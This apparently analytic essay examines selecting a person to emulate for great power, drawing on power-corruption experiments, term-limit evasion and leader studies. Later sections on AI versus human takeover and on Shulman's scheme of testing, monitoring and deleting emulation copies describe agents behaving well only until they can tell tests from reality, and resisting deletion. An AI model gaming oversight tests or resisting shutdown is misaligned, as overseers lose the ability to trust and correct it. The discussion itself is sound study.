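The validity figures for integrity tests come from employees, who could lose their jobs or go to prison for misconduct. Many of those who behaved well may have done so partly for that reason. The tests may therefore measure fear of punishment as well as conscience, and that fear would no longer restrain an emulation that nobody could punish.

No researcher has validated any test against behaviour under near-total power. Doing so would require many rulers who took the test before gaining power and then governed without effective limits. Few rulers have governed that way, and none is known to have taken such a test. Even a valid test would not show whether power later changes people who passed it honestly.

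Researchers could at least find out whether tests become less accurate as supervision weakens. They could test several thousand junior officials, keep the scores secret from whoever decides on promotions, and follow the officials for 20 or 30 years. Some would stay in closely supervised jobs, while others would rise to run agencies, courts or companies with little oversight. If the scores predicted misconduct well in the first group but poorly in the second, selectors should give them little weight in choosing a template. If they predicted it equally well in both, that would be some reassurance, but limited, because even the head of an agency can be dismissed.

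## Experiments on what power does to people

Experimenters can get a rough idea of how power affects people by giving it to people at random and recording what they do with it. This can take an afternoon, whereas following officials through their careers would take 20 or 30 years.

### Change, revelation and selection

When a popular ruler becomes a tyrant, power may have changed the ruler's character, or it may only have revealed what was already there by removing the need to please anyone. The political system may also favour corruptible people, so that someone like this was always likely to end up in charge. More than one of these explanations can be true.

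The precautions needed in choosing a person to emulate depend on why power and corruption go together. If corruptible people are better at obtaining power, recruiters need to look beyond those who push themselves forward. If power mainly reveals character, a good enough test could identify the dangerous candidates before the scan. But if power changes people, a sound candidate could become dangerous later, and no test of the living person could rule that out.

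Corruption among the powerful could mean that power corrupts or that corrupt people seek power, as Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. The careers of real leaders are little help in telling these explanations apart.

A well-designed experiment could separate them. Researchers would first measure everyone's honesty and ask who wanted to be in charge. They would then assign power at random and observe the same people before, during and after they held it. If the people who wanted power were already less honest, that would be evidence of selection. If power reveals character, it should make dishonest people behave much worse and honest people hardly any worse. If it changes character, some of the bad behaviour should continue after people lose their power. No experiment described here has all of these features, but Bendahan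 and colleagues' has several.

### Leaders and followers in a Swiss business school

In *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis define power as having the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others. Bendahan and colleagues therefore varied how many followers a leader had and how many options the leader could choose from in their first experiment.

Researchers recruited 478 business students and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide points, worth $5.60 per hundred, with one or three followers sitting in the same room. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could instead give everyone 210, which increased the total. The antisocial option gave the leader 50 extra points but reduced the followers' combined points by 60. Some leaders also had a "very antisocial" option, which gave them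 150 extra points and reduced the followers' combined points by 180. The instructions labelled the first division as the default, but did not call any option prosocial or antisocial.

| Followers | Options | Chance that a leader chose an antisocial option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% |

The percentages are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. Adding followers had about the same effect as adding an option, and leaders with both were twice as likely to take the money as leaders with neither. The researchers assigned the conditions at random, so ambition cannot explain the difference. But even with the least power, about four in ten leaders made their group poorer to earn an extra $2.80.

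### Honest leaders over fifteen rounds

The second experiment followed the same people as their power grew. Several weeks beforehand, students filled in a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty. Just before the game, the researchers asked everyone what a "responsible leader" should do. About 81% chose the default division, 16% the equal one and 3% the antisocial one. The researchers announced these results to the students, so leaders knew what their group expected.

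The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. The points were worth less this time, so the antisocial option gave the leader an extra $1 per round. All leaders started with one follower and three options, and 96 kept these throughout. The other 72 received two more followers in the second stage and the very antisocial option, worth an extra $3, in the third. The table shows the average number of antisocial choices out of five, calculated from the averages and correlations in the paper.

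| Stage | Leaders whose power grew | Leaders whose power stayed low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The groups already differed in the first stage, when both had the same power. This must be chance, but it exaggerates some of the paper's comparisons. For example, among leaders who had said that a responsible leader would not choose the antisocial option, 81% of those whose power grew chose it at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53% of the others. Part of that gap was there from the start. The change within each group is better evidence: by the end, leaders whose power grew made about one more antisocial choice in every five than they had at the start, while the others hardly changed.

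The results don't show corruption building up gradually, though Bendahan and colleagues suggest it might. Leaders whose power stayed low were no worse after 15 rounds than after five, so time alone did not corrupt them. The others got worse when the researchers gave them more power, and most of the change came with the very antisocial option.

Honest leaders tended to make fewer antisocial choices at every stage. The correlation between honesty and antisocial choices was −0.30 in the first stage, −0.32 in the second and −0.22 in the third. But growing power worsened their behavior by about as much as it worsened other leaders'.

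The researchers conclude that honesty did not protect leaders from corruption, which is a little too strong for a group of 72. Given the margin of error, corruption among leaders one standard deviation above average in honesty could have increased about 30% less than average, or 50% more. Honesty may therefore have protected people slightly, but full protection is unlikely given these results.

The researchers also measured testosterone in saliva. Power had more than twice as large an effect on leaders with high testosterone as on those with low testosterone. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers did not assign testosterone at random. Men had over five times as much testosterone as women, which makes its effect hard to separate from other differences between the sexes, even though the researchers controlled for sex. Power also increased antisocial choices among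 leaders with low testosterone, so screening for the hormone would not remove the problem. An emulation would have no glands, so its operators would have to decide which hormonal signals its brain received.

### Whether power changed them

Bendahan and colleagues explain their findings with a simple model. A leader chooses how much to take, x, when the group thinks that anything up to n is acceptable. The leader's satisfaction is

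U = L + lx − β(p) × max(x − n, 0),

where L is what the leader starts with, l is the gain from each unit taken, and β(p) is the psychological cost of each unit taken beyond the acceptable amount. Leaders exceed n when l is greater than β(p). The researchers assume that β falls as power, p, rises, so that powerful people feel less bad about breaking the rules. If this is true, power changes people.

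But leaders could have behaved in the same way without changing. With one follower, the antisocial option left that person with 10 points instead of 70. With three, it left each of them with 50. Someone unwilling to leave a classmate with almost nothing might have accepted the milder outcome, a possibility that Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge. The very antisocial option also paid three times as much. A leader who would feel equally guilty about breaking the rule whatever the amount might refuse $1 and accept $3 without having changed.

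The researchers could have tested this by adding a final stage in which every leader had one follower and three options again. If leaders who had held more power went back to their old behaviour, power had probably just given them better opportunities. If they stayed more selfish, power had changed them, at least for a while.

Mead et al. (2018) tested more directly for a change in character by measuring whether gaining power alters people's narcissism scores. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports that power raised the exploitative and entitled part of narcissism, and that its harmful effects appeared when it went to the people who most wanted it. This combines all three explanations, since people who seek power may be the ones it changes most, in a direction they already leaned. A higher score could still reflect a passing mood, because people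 who have just been put in charge have some reason to feel important.

Whether power changes people or reveals what they were already like matters less if no one can find out beforehand how large a reward it would take for them to abuse it. A candidate who would abuse power only for an enormous reward could pass every feasible test, and the result for everyone else would be much the same as if power had changed that person.

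### When morality is part of someone's identity

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found that power made some people more selfish and others less selfish, depending on their moral identity. Moral identity is how central qualities such as fairness and kindness are to a person's sense of who they are.

In a survey of 173 working adults, people with a weak moral identity were more likely to act in their own interest when they felt powerful, and people with a strong one were less likely to. A survey cannot show whether the feeling of power or the behavior came first, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 102 students. Some wrote about a time when they had power and others about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if the group took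 too many, nobody would win.

Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among those who had written about having power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. The researchers' explanation is that feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a decision and made the others less alert to it.

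This seems to contradict Bendahan and colleagues, who found that honest leaders got worse too. One possible reason is that the studies measured different traits, since a person may rarely lie without thinking of morality as central to who they are. A more important difference is that DeCelles and colleagues' students all had the same options and faced the same temptation, so the memory of power could affect only their state of mind. Bendahan's leaders had real power over other people's money, and those with more power had better opportunities to take some of that money. Perhaps feeling powerful brings out people's values, while the opportunities that come with real power test whether they stick to them.

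The experiment was also small. Dividing the students by both essay and moral identity left only about 25 in each group, too few to measure a one-point difference precisely.

Other studies support the idea that power brings out existing tendencies. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017) describes an experiment in which feeling powerful made people who keep score in relationships give more work to a partner, while people who care about others' needs took on more themselves. In another experiment, four students shared a pool of 400 tokens. Being called the leader made competitive and individualistic students take more, because they felt entitled to them, but had no effect on cooperative students. At work, according to the Rotterdam School of Management, people who tend to be less selfish become more helpful when they have power.

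Nautilus concludes that "nice people don't suddenly become tyrants". They may not change suddenly, but the evidence on how power affects them is mixed. It made nice people better in two of these experiments, left them unchanged in a third and made them worse in Bendahan's. Good character seems to help, so selectors have reason to look for it, but they don't have good reason to assume it will be enough.

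### Asking people to remember power

Much of the research on power uses the kind of essay that DeCelles and colleagues used. Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) reported some of the best-known early results in *From power to action*. People who had thought about having power were more likely to do something about an annoying fan that was blowing on them, and more likely to act in a social dilemma, whether acting helped or harmed the group. These results suggest that power makes people more likely to act rather than more selfish.

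The method is cheap and ethical, but remembering a time you managed a shop is not much like managing one. Participants may also guess what the researchers expect and go along with it. *Low power individuals in social power research*, by Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, found that many studies also lack a neutral group. In those studies, if people who remember having power behave differently from people who remember being powerless, the cause may be powerlessness rather than power. DeCelles and colleagues' experiment avoided this problem by having its comparison group write about an ordinary day.

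Psychologists have failed to repeat many well-known results from priming, the broader technique of activating an idea and looking for its effect on behaviour. Power research has also had problems. *Power and hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) reported that powerful people condemned cheating more than powerless people did, yet cheated more themselves. Stapel later admitted inventing data for other papers, so the finding needs support from laboratories unconnected to him. Later work on moral dilemmas, summarized in Science Trends' *Powerful People And Moral Decisions*, found that power affected how people reasoned but usually not what they decided.

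The best check on the recall method comes from combining many experiments. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. The experiments gave people temporary power or the feeling of it, then measured helping, donating, cooperating and similar behaviour. On average, power had no significant effect. The average difference was −0.03 standard deviations in the 66 results from experiments that evoked an experience of power, such as a memory, and −0.10 in the 29 from experiments that gave people an actual position of power. Neither average was significantly different from zero.

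Although the average effect was near zero, the true effects in these experiments varied with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so power seems to have made people much more helpful in some experiments and much less helpful in others. Zhu and colleagues found that power increased helpfulness by 0.75 standard deviations when other people could see the behaviour and reduced it by 0.37 when they could not, though the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance.

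That would be an important finding for anyone planning to supervise an emulation, but it needs checking. The result for visible behaviour rests on only ten effects. Four of them appear to come from two experiments, each listed once as unpublished work and once as a published article, with the same numbers of participants and the same share of women. These four are among the largest of the ten. Elsewhere in the list, several estimates are negative although their margins of error are entirely positive. It is still plausible that powerful people behave better in public, but 0.75 is probably too high.

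A much larger review, Sabey and colleagues' *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), combined 1,712 results from 269,534 people. It tested a theory that power directs people's attention towards rewards and makes them less inhibited, while powerlessness makes them cautious and alert to threats. The evidence supported both halves, especially the half about rewards. Power seemed to affect behaviour more through people's emotions than through their thinking.

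Less inhibited people may do more good or more harm. The W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) reports that power was linked to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. Tyler Sabey, who led the review, compares power to caffeine and thinks it magnifies traits people already have. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the theory he tested is about the average effects of power. To show that power magnifies character, researchers have to measure character first. Bendahan and DeCelles each did this, but their results disagree.

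### Power and responsibility

Some people respond to power by feeling responsible for the people who depend on them. In *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, Tost (2015) distinguishes holding a powerful position from feeling powerful, and calls for more attention to the link between power and responsibility. Recall studies might miss this effect, because writing an essay about a past job might bring back the confidence without the duties.

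*Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) reports experiments with 824 people. Those in powerful roles were more willing than those in high-status roles (roles that others respect) to help someone or prevent harm when doing so would hurt their own reputation. In a further study of 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave away more in an anonymous game like Bendahan's, while those who felt they had high status gave less. The researchers did not assign feelings of power in that study, so generous people may simply have felt more powerful. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that power always makes people selfish when they are anonymous.

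Whether powerful people feel responsible may depend on how strongly they identify with their group. *The interplay between social identification and social power within groups* reports a study of leaders and an experiment. In both, powerful people felt more responsible than powerless people when they identified strongly with their shared group. This could be a problem for emulations. A newly emulated person would remember having a body and presumably still feel human, but after many years among other emulations, they might feel closer to those emulations than to the people they were supposed to look after.

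How people come to power may also matter. In the last of Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky's studies, people who held power illegitimately were stricter with themselves than with others, the opposite of hypocrisy. If that result is sound, careful selection has a drawback, because a person who has beaten a thousand rivals in tests of honesty might feel entitled to break rules written for less trustworthy people. Selectors could reduce this risk by choosing at random among the candidates who pass and telling the winner that the choice was random.

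### From three dollars to an emulation

The most tempting option in Bendahan's second experiment was worth an extra $3 per round, and leaders left with about $59 on average. An emulation might be able to take a company or a country. Larger rewards would tempt more people, but the harm would also be larger, and many students who took a few dollars from classmates would never steal from a stranger's bank account. Some may have treated the experiment as a game where the aim was to take the most points. The experiment could therefore exaggerate how many people would do something terrible.

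Observation probably biases the results in the other direction. Leaders were anonymous to one another, but they knew researchers would analyse every choice. An emulation that controlled its own records could hide its actions even from its owners.

The participants were mostly about 21 years old and held power for no longer than a single session. They never had to decide whether to give it up, and nobody flattered them or plotted against them. They also made only 15 decisions. If each decision were independent, someone who resisted temptation 99.9% of the time would usually get through 15 decisions without giving in, but would have a 63% chance of giving in at least once in 1,000 decisions. An emulation with no fixed term would face far more than 1,000.

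We therefore shouldn't use these experiments to estimate how likely power is to make a sound person dangerous. But they do give selectors reason not to expect an honest person to behave equally well at every level of power. Bendahan and colleagues recommend limiting leaders' discretion. In their first experiment, leaders without the very antisocial option were about 20 percentage points less likely to make an antisocial choice.

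Emulation would make a much better experiment possible. Researchers could start two copies of a person from the same saved state, give power to only one, and compare what they did, which is impossible with living people. They could then take the power away and see whether the copies still differed. But the copy given power would have to believe that the power was real, and a clever copy might behave well until it was sure of this.

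## Rulers who could refuse to step down

The students in Bendahan and colleagues' experiments had to give up their power when the session ended. A president with loyal judges and generals may be able to stay in office after their legal term ends. National leaders are therefore the closest real cases to an emulation that holds great power with no fixed end, although even the most powerful leaders depend on other people and grow old.

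### What presidents do when their terms run out

Most presidential systems limit how long one person can serve, usually to two terms. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examined the 234 times a president reached the limit in 106 countries between 2000 and 2018. There were 60 attempts to get round the limit, including six to benefit a past or future president, and 40 of the 60 succeeded. The researchers put the share who tried at about a third, but 60 out of 234 is 26%. They put it at about half outside the strongest democracies.

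The table gives the main method in each attempt.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Asking courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the president could control | 6 | 2 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 |

None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. In Rwanda, 3.6 million people signed petitions asking for Paul Kagame to be allowed another term, parliament passed an amendment that could keep him in office until 2034, and 98.9% of voters approved it. Kagame then accepted, saying he did not think the country needed "an eternal leader". If emulations behaved like these presidents, a limit on their power would be of little use as long as they, or people who owed them their jobs, could change it.

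Public resistance stopped 12 of the 15 amendments that failed. In Paraguay in 2017, protesters set fire to the Congress building, the Catholic Church opposed the change, and President Horacio Cartes gave up the attempt. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters burned down parliament and the army forced out Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled for 27 years. The only national court to stop an attempt was Colombia's constitutional court, which blocked a third term for Álvaro Uribe in 2010. Courts had a part in 30% of the successful attempts.

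In *The Threat to Latin American Term Limits*, Gedan describes a newer legal tactic. Opponents of term limits in Bolivia, El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua argued in court that the limits conflict with human rights. An emulation that would be deleted when its term ended would have a much stronger human-rights case than any president.

Presidents have kept trying to stay past their term limits since 2018. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026), a report for the American organization Freedom House, counts 36 countries whose current head of state has changed the limits or benefited from a change. In 2025, presidents in six countries extended their stay or cleared the way to do so. One was Nayib Bukele of El Salvador, whose allies in the legislature abolished term limits. Because the report does not count the presidents who left on time, it cannot show whether a larger share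 now try to stay.

It also describes two failed attempts to stay in power. In Senegal, the Constitutional Council stopped Macky Sall from delaying the 2024 election, so a court can help when the public is also pushing back. In Indonesia, powerful members of Joko Widodo's own coalition prevented him from seeking a third term.

African countries whose leaders have evaded term limits are much less free than those that uphold them. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) gives the first group a median freedom score of 21 out of 100 and the second a median of 65. This doesn't show that overstaying causes repression, because a president who has already silenced the opposition can stay more easily.

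About three-quarters of presidents made no serious attempt to stay in power, but some of them left only because they had no choice. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay but had not tried because he knew he would fail. The 26% figure therefore probably underestimates how many presidents would stay if nothing stopped them. The higher rate outside the strongest democracies also suggests this, though strong democracies may elect people who are more willing to leave.

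Presidents also care about what happens to them after they leave office. Versteeg and colleagues cite research finding that leaders are more likely to step down if they expect good treatment, and an argument that presidents comply more readily with term limits that let them run again after a term out of office. An emulation that expected to be deleted at the end of its term would have good reason to resist. Its owners could instead promise to keep it running in retirement, or to pause it and restart it on a set date, but this would help only if the emulation had grounds to believe them.

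### Which presidents try to stay

If a president's personality predicts overstaying, selectors could look for the same traits in candidates for emulation. In a post on the Journal of Politics blog, the political scientist Ignacio Arana Araya reports that 31 of 302 Latin American presidents who governed between 1945 and 2012 tried to overstay. They made 40 attempts, and 29 succeeded. The share who tried is lower than in Versteeg's study partly because Arana Araya includes everyone who governed for at least six months, even those who never reached a term limit.

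Arana Araya asked experts to rate presidents' dominance, meaning how much they liked to outdo others, impose their will and control their circumstances. In his statistical model, the chance that a president would try to overstay rose from 0.2% at the lowest level of dominance to 16.3% at the highest. The chance was 1.4% for presidents with the most political experience and 9% for those with none. He suggests that newcomers see fewer obstacles and have absorbed fewer of the unwritten rules of politics.

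The result for dominance has the same weakness as the ratings of American presidents' narcissism. The experts knew which presidents had tried to stay, and may have rated them as more dominant because of it. The result for experience is more convincing because it comes from biographical records. *Identifying Autocratizers with Ignacio Arana Araya* (Marcellus, 2026) describes a new book that extends the research to 2021 and again finds that dominant and inexperienced presidents are more likely to try to overstay. Assertive presidents who took risks were more likely to expand their formal powers.

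This complicates the hope of avoiding ambitious politicians by emulating a scientist or someone chosen by lottery. Such a person might want power less but would also know less about how to hold it. Selectors could look for people who have left a lesser office on time, though as Rawlings shows, they would need to find out why. Dominance alone would be a poor test, since even the most dominant presidents had only about a one in six chance of trying to stay in office.

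### What changes when a ruler dies

If a ruler's character made little difference to a country, it would matter less whose mind ended up in charge. Historians have long argued about how much difference it makes. Comparing countries before and after a change of leader does not settle the question, because a bad economy can bring a leader down. To avoid this problem, Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths does not usually depend on the economy.

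They found 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 with enough economic data. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with that in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then squared these changes, divided each by what the country's ordinary ups and downs would produce, and averaged the results. This average, J, should be close to 1 if leaders make no difference, but it was 1.312. When they repeated the test on dates five or six years before the deaths, they found nothing unusual.

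They converted J into the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average:

θ = σ × √((J − 1) / T),

where σ is the typical size of a country's yearly fluctuations in growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is the five years on each side. This gives 6 × √(0.312 / 5), or about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. The formula assumes that a new leader's quality is unrelated to the old one's. If successors tend to resemble the leaders they replace, the true effect is larger.

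Nearly all of this effect came from autocracies. Deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. For autocrats, the estimated effect was 2.1 percentage points a year (J = 1.621), enough to make a country about 50% richer after 20 years. Effects were strongest where autocrats faced no political parties or legislature. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after his death. Mozambique's shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986.

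Those two countries improved, but others did worse, and the average change across all 57 deaths was very close to zero. Unchecked rule therefore looks like a gamble on one person's qualities. Giving an emulation few restraints would presumably be a similar gamble. However, a ruler can be good for growth and still be cruel.

Jones and Olken also looked for signs that leaders get worse with time. If power steadily spoiled them, growth should improve more after the death of someone who had ruled for decades than after that of a newcomer. They found no such pattern, nor any link with the leader's age. This is weak evidence against such a decline. Incompetent rulers may lose power early, so that those who last were better to begin with, which could hide a later decline. A ruler might also become more brutal without affecting growth.

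Later researchers have questioned how much credit or blame any one leader deserves. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the separate contributions of 650 leaders who had served at least three years. Only about 45 of them, or 7%, had an effect distinguishable from zero. The best was Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, and the worst was Raoul Cédras, a general whose coup in Haiti led to severe foreign sanctions.

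Average growth during a leader's time in office was almost useless as a measure of the leader's effect, because growth depends so much on luck and on the country. In simulations, it was less accurate than assuming that no leader had any effect. Autocrats did not dominate the list of 45. Their quality seems to vary more, but growth in their countries is also more erratic, which makes it harder to tell whether the leader is responsible.

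The finding that leaders matter still stands. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) developed a test to separate leaders' effects from chance, and found significant effects of political leaders, particularly outside democracies. But showing that leaders differ is much easier than identifying the good ones. A programme that scanned a former president because the economy boomed while they were in office would mostly be selecting for luck.

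### Commodus, Museveni and Washington

Economic growth is a poor guide to whether a ruler stayed benevolent, so people arguing about power and character often turn to famous examples. Rome's adopted emperors look like a success for careful selection. The emperor Nerva, who had no children, adopted the general Trajan in 97. Hadrian, Antoninus Pius and Marcus Aurelius also came to power by adoption, and historians have long counted all four adopted emperors among Rome's best rulers. Marcus had a surviving son, Commodus, and made him co-emperor. Commodus ruled alone from 180, had senators executed and fought in public as a gladiator. In 192 members of his household had a wrestler strangle him, and a civil war followed.

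The earlier emperors adopted their successors mainly out of necessity, because they had no surviving sons, which weakens the usual moral that emperors should have gone on choosing successors by merit. Commodus also differed from his predecessors in age. He was 18 when he became sole ruler, whereas Trajan, Hadrian, Antoninus and Marcus were all about 40 or older. The historian Cassius Dio, a senator who lived through the reign, thought Commodus was weak and easily led rather than wicked by nature, and that he learned cruelty from his companions. If Dio was right, the selection failed because it put an immature person in a position that made him worse.

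Senators like Dio wrote much of the Roman history that survives, and they tended to judge emperors by their treatment of senators. Trajan conquered Dacia, in what is now Romania, and the Dacians he killed or enslaved are unlikely to have thought him benevolent.

Yoweri Museveni of Uganda is a clearer case of a reformer who hardened. After taking power in a rebellion in 1986, he blamed Africa's problems on "leaders who want to overstay in power", as Grothe and Vaughan recount. Uganda's parliament removed the two-term limit for presidents in 2005 and the age limit in 2017. Museveni won another election in January 2026, at 81, and security forces responded violently to the protests that followed. Forty years in power may have changed his mind. But he may also never have meant the principle to apply to himself, since in 1986 it counted only against his rivals.

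Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua would have fooled a more careful observer. He helped overthrow a dictatorship in 1979, led the country through the 1980s, and handed over power in 1990 after losing an election. Selectors could hardly have asked for better evidence of restraint. But he was elected again, returned to office in 2007, abolished term limits, and remains in office.

George Washington gave up power twice. He resigned command of the army in 1783, after winning the American War of Independence, and declined to seek a third term as president in 1796, though no law prevented it. This is strong evidence of restraint, since many people in his position would have stayed. But he was 65 when he left the presidency, weary of politics and fond of his estate, and he died less than three years later. An emulation would not grow old and might have no home to return to, so it could have less reason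 to step down. Washington also kept people in slavery while he was president, so his willingness to give up political power did not extend to the power he held over them.

Famous examples are a bad guide to how often power corrupts, partly because rulers who overstay are in office longer. Suppose 17% of presidents overstay, the share of successful attempts in Versteeg's figures, and that they last 30 years while everyone else leaves after eight. At any moment, more than 40% of the presidents in office would be overstayers. Someone who looked at current presidents, or at a list of long-serving leaders, would conclude that power corrupts nearly half the people who get it.

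Hindsight also biases the evidence. Once a ruler has become a tyrant, biographers search his youth for signs of cruelty and usually find some, but nobody searches the youth of harmless people the same way. A ruler may keep a good reputation only because he died before he could lose it. The best way to avoid these biases is to choose a moment of decision in advance and count everyone who reached it, as Versteeg and colleagues did.

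Bad rulers' tendency to stay in power for a long time would be a practical problem with emulations as well as a statistical one. If a government put one emulation after another in charge, and each had a 17% chance of making its position permanent, the chance that one of the first four would do so is 1 − 0.83⁴, or about 53%.

### Why a human takeover might be especially bad

Versteeg and colleagues found that 46 of the 60 attempts by presidents to overstay their terms came from leaders who first took power through democratic elections. A person who used advanced AI to seize control of the world would be more unusual than these presidents. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson argued that such a person might treat the world worse than an AI that seized it.

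Davidson argues that evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, and that people still often gain by behaving badly. AI developers, by contrast, can try to reward only good behaviour, and can watch an AI far more closely than a society can watch its members. Davidson therefore expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, but thinks later training methods could make them less kind.

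But a person who seized control of the world would not be randomly chosen. People vary enormously in kindness, and Davidson expects those willing to take over to be more self-obsessed than most and more likely to have dark traits. Some might be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely of an AI, and a sadistic ruler would want people to suffer rather than just neglect them.

The same reasoning counts against an AI that seizes power, perhaps more heavily. We know roughly what people want, including love, friendship and games, whereas a future AI could value almost anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people's goodness averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that only those below −2 would seize power. Those people would average about −2.4. If AI systems averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 3, those below the same cutoff would average about −3.6. The AI systems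 that seized power would then be worse on average than the people who did, even though AI systems as a whole would be better than people.

But Davidson points out that whether someone seizes power probably depends less on how good their aims are than on whether they respect laws and other people's freedom. An AI or a person might have good aims but too little respect for those limits. Someone who longed to end poverty could pass every test for dark traits and still take over a country to do it. Screening would have to cover a candidate's willingness to be overruled as well as their kindness.

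Davidson also suggested that a human ruler might behave better after taking power, because people often harm others to get ahead and someone who already has everything has less reason to. This would be reassuring if ambition were the main cause of cruelty, but not if the ruler enjoys being cruel. On balance, Davidson leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

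Some commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed with *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One thought the essay's own arguments made a human takeover look better on average. Another argued that once people are fed and safe, most of what they want involves other people, whether love or seeing everyone cower, so even a selfish ruler would keep humanity alive. In this view, as long as people survive, life might improve later.

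A critic replied that a ruler could satisfy such wishes in terrible ways, or replace people with funnier, more attractive AI companions. The critic added that past conquerors were sometimes decent to the people around them because they needed those people's help. Hitler protected his inner circle while he murdered millions, and we do not know what he would have done if he hadn't needed anyone. Both sides were guessing, because no one has ever had that much power.

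Davidson's point about selection applies fully to a dictator who orders a scan of his own brain, but much less to someone a careful programme has chosen from a thousand candidates, because that person has not had to push anyone aside. If that person's emulation later seized power anyway, that would strongly suggest that the programme had chosen badly or that power had changed the emulation, and by then it would be too late to choose again.

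One commenter listed more basic reasons to prefer Stalin to a hostile AI. A human tyrant has to sleep, wants to be loved, has a single body that others can harm, and eventually dies, perhaps leaving kinder heirs. Another commenter replied that a tyrant with powerful AI might escape most of these limits. An emulated tyrant would be free of nearly all of them from the start, and might keep only the wish to be loved.

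## Many copies of one person: Shulman's 2010 proposal and Hanson's reply

A ruler or government could use copies of one trusted person to replace officials who might refuse orders. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a way to keep such copies loyal and thinks it could be reliable enough for them to run an army or police force.

### Saving a trusted state

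The method starts with a saved state of an emulation whose motives seem good. Operators start many copies from it and put them through psychological tests and staged situations, which might include a fake bribe or a fake coup. They also observe the software directly while each copy decides what to do. Every copy starts with the same motives, so the operators also learn about copies they have not started yet. If they are satisfied, they start as many copies as they need from the same state and put them to work.

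Working copies would change with experience, as people do. Each one therefore works only briefly before the operators delete it and start a fresh copy from the original state, without any grudges or new loyalties the last one picked up. Shulman points out that employers would also have a commercial reason to do this. If they saved a worker at peak alertness and used that state for every short task, they might get several times as much work from the same hardware.

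Testing copies would make rare failures much easier to study than they are in astronauts. If n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the operators could be fairly sure that a copy would fail in fewer than one shift in 1,000. Nobody has evidence this good about a living candidate. But if the copies went on to work a million shifts, the same result would still be consistent with nearly 1,000 failures.

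The calculation also assumes that the trials are like the real work. In *The Age of Em*, which forecasts an economy run by emulations (or "ems"), Hanson (2016) expects ems to agree to occasional tests in simulations they cannot tell from reality. An em in an unusual situation would then suspect a test and be especially loyal. A chance to seize power is very unusual, so good behaviour in a staged coup would be weak evidence of how copies would behave in a real one. The same suspicion might restrain copies in a real coup, but only until they found a way to tell a test from reality.

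Replacing copies frequently would help most against slow changes of character. If 40 years in power hardened Museveni, a copy that served for a single day would not have time to change in that way. However, the leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment behaved worse within one session, as soon as they had more to gain, and a copy could do the same within its day of service.

A saved state also goes out of date. A copy started in June from a state saved in January knows nothing about the months between, so somebody has to brief it. Whoever writes the briefing can strongly influence an official who has no recent memories to check it against. For work that takes longer to learn, Shulman suggests letting a copy learn what it needs and then saving a new state. But the copy's values might change while it learns, and every copy made from the new state would inherit the change, so the operators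 would have to repeat the tests.

### Why a copy might accept deletion

The method depends on copies who do not resist being replaced. Some might accept deletion because of what they believe about survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is psychological connectedness or continuity, rather than personal identity itself. Connectedness means direct links between a person at two times, such as a memory of an experience or an intention carried out later. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connections, which can link an old woman to her childhood self even if she remembers little of that time. Someone who holds this view might consider being deleted in the evening and replaced by a copy from the night before no worse than waking up with no memory of a party.

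Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought the person would survive, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. In a larger 2020 survey, 35% chose survival and 40% chose death. The person the machine builds remembers everything up to the journey, but a copy facing deletion has to take comfort in the survival of someone who will never remember its last day. Shulman acknowledges that the 2009 survey did not ask about this second case.

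Other copies might accept deletion for the sake of a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Someone who cared only about results might agree to be replaced by a copy that would do more good.

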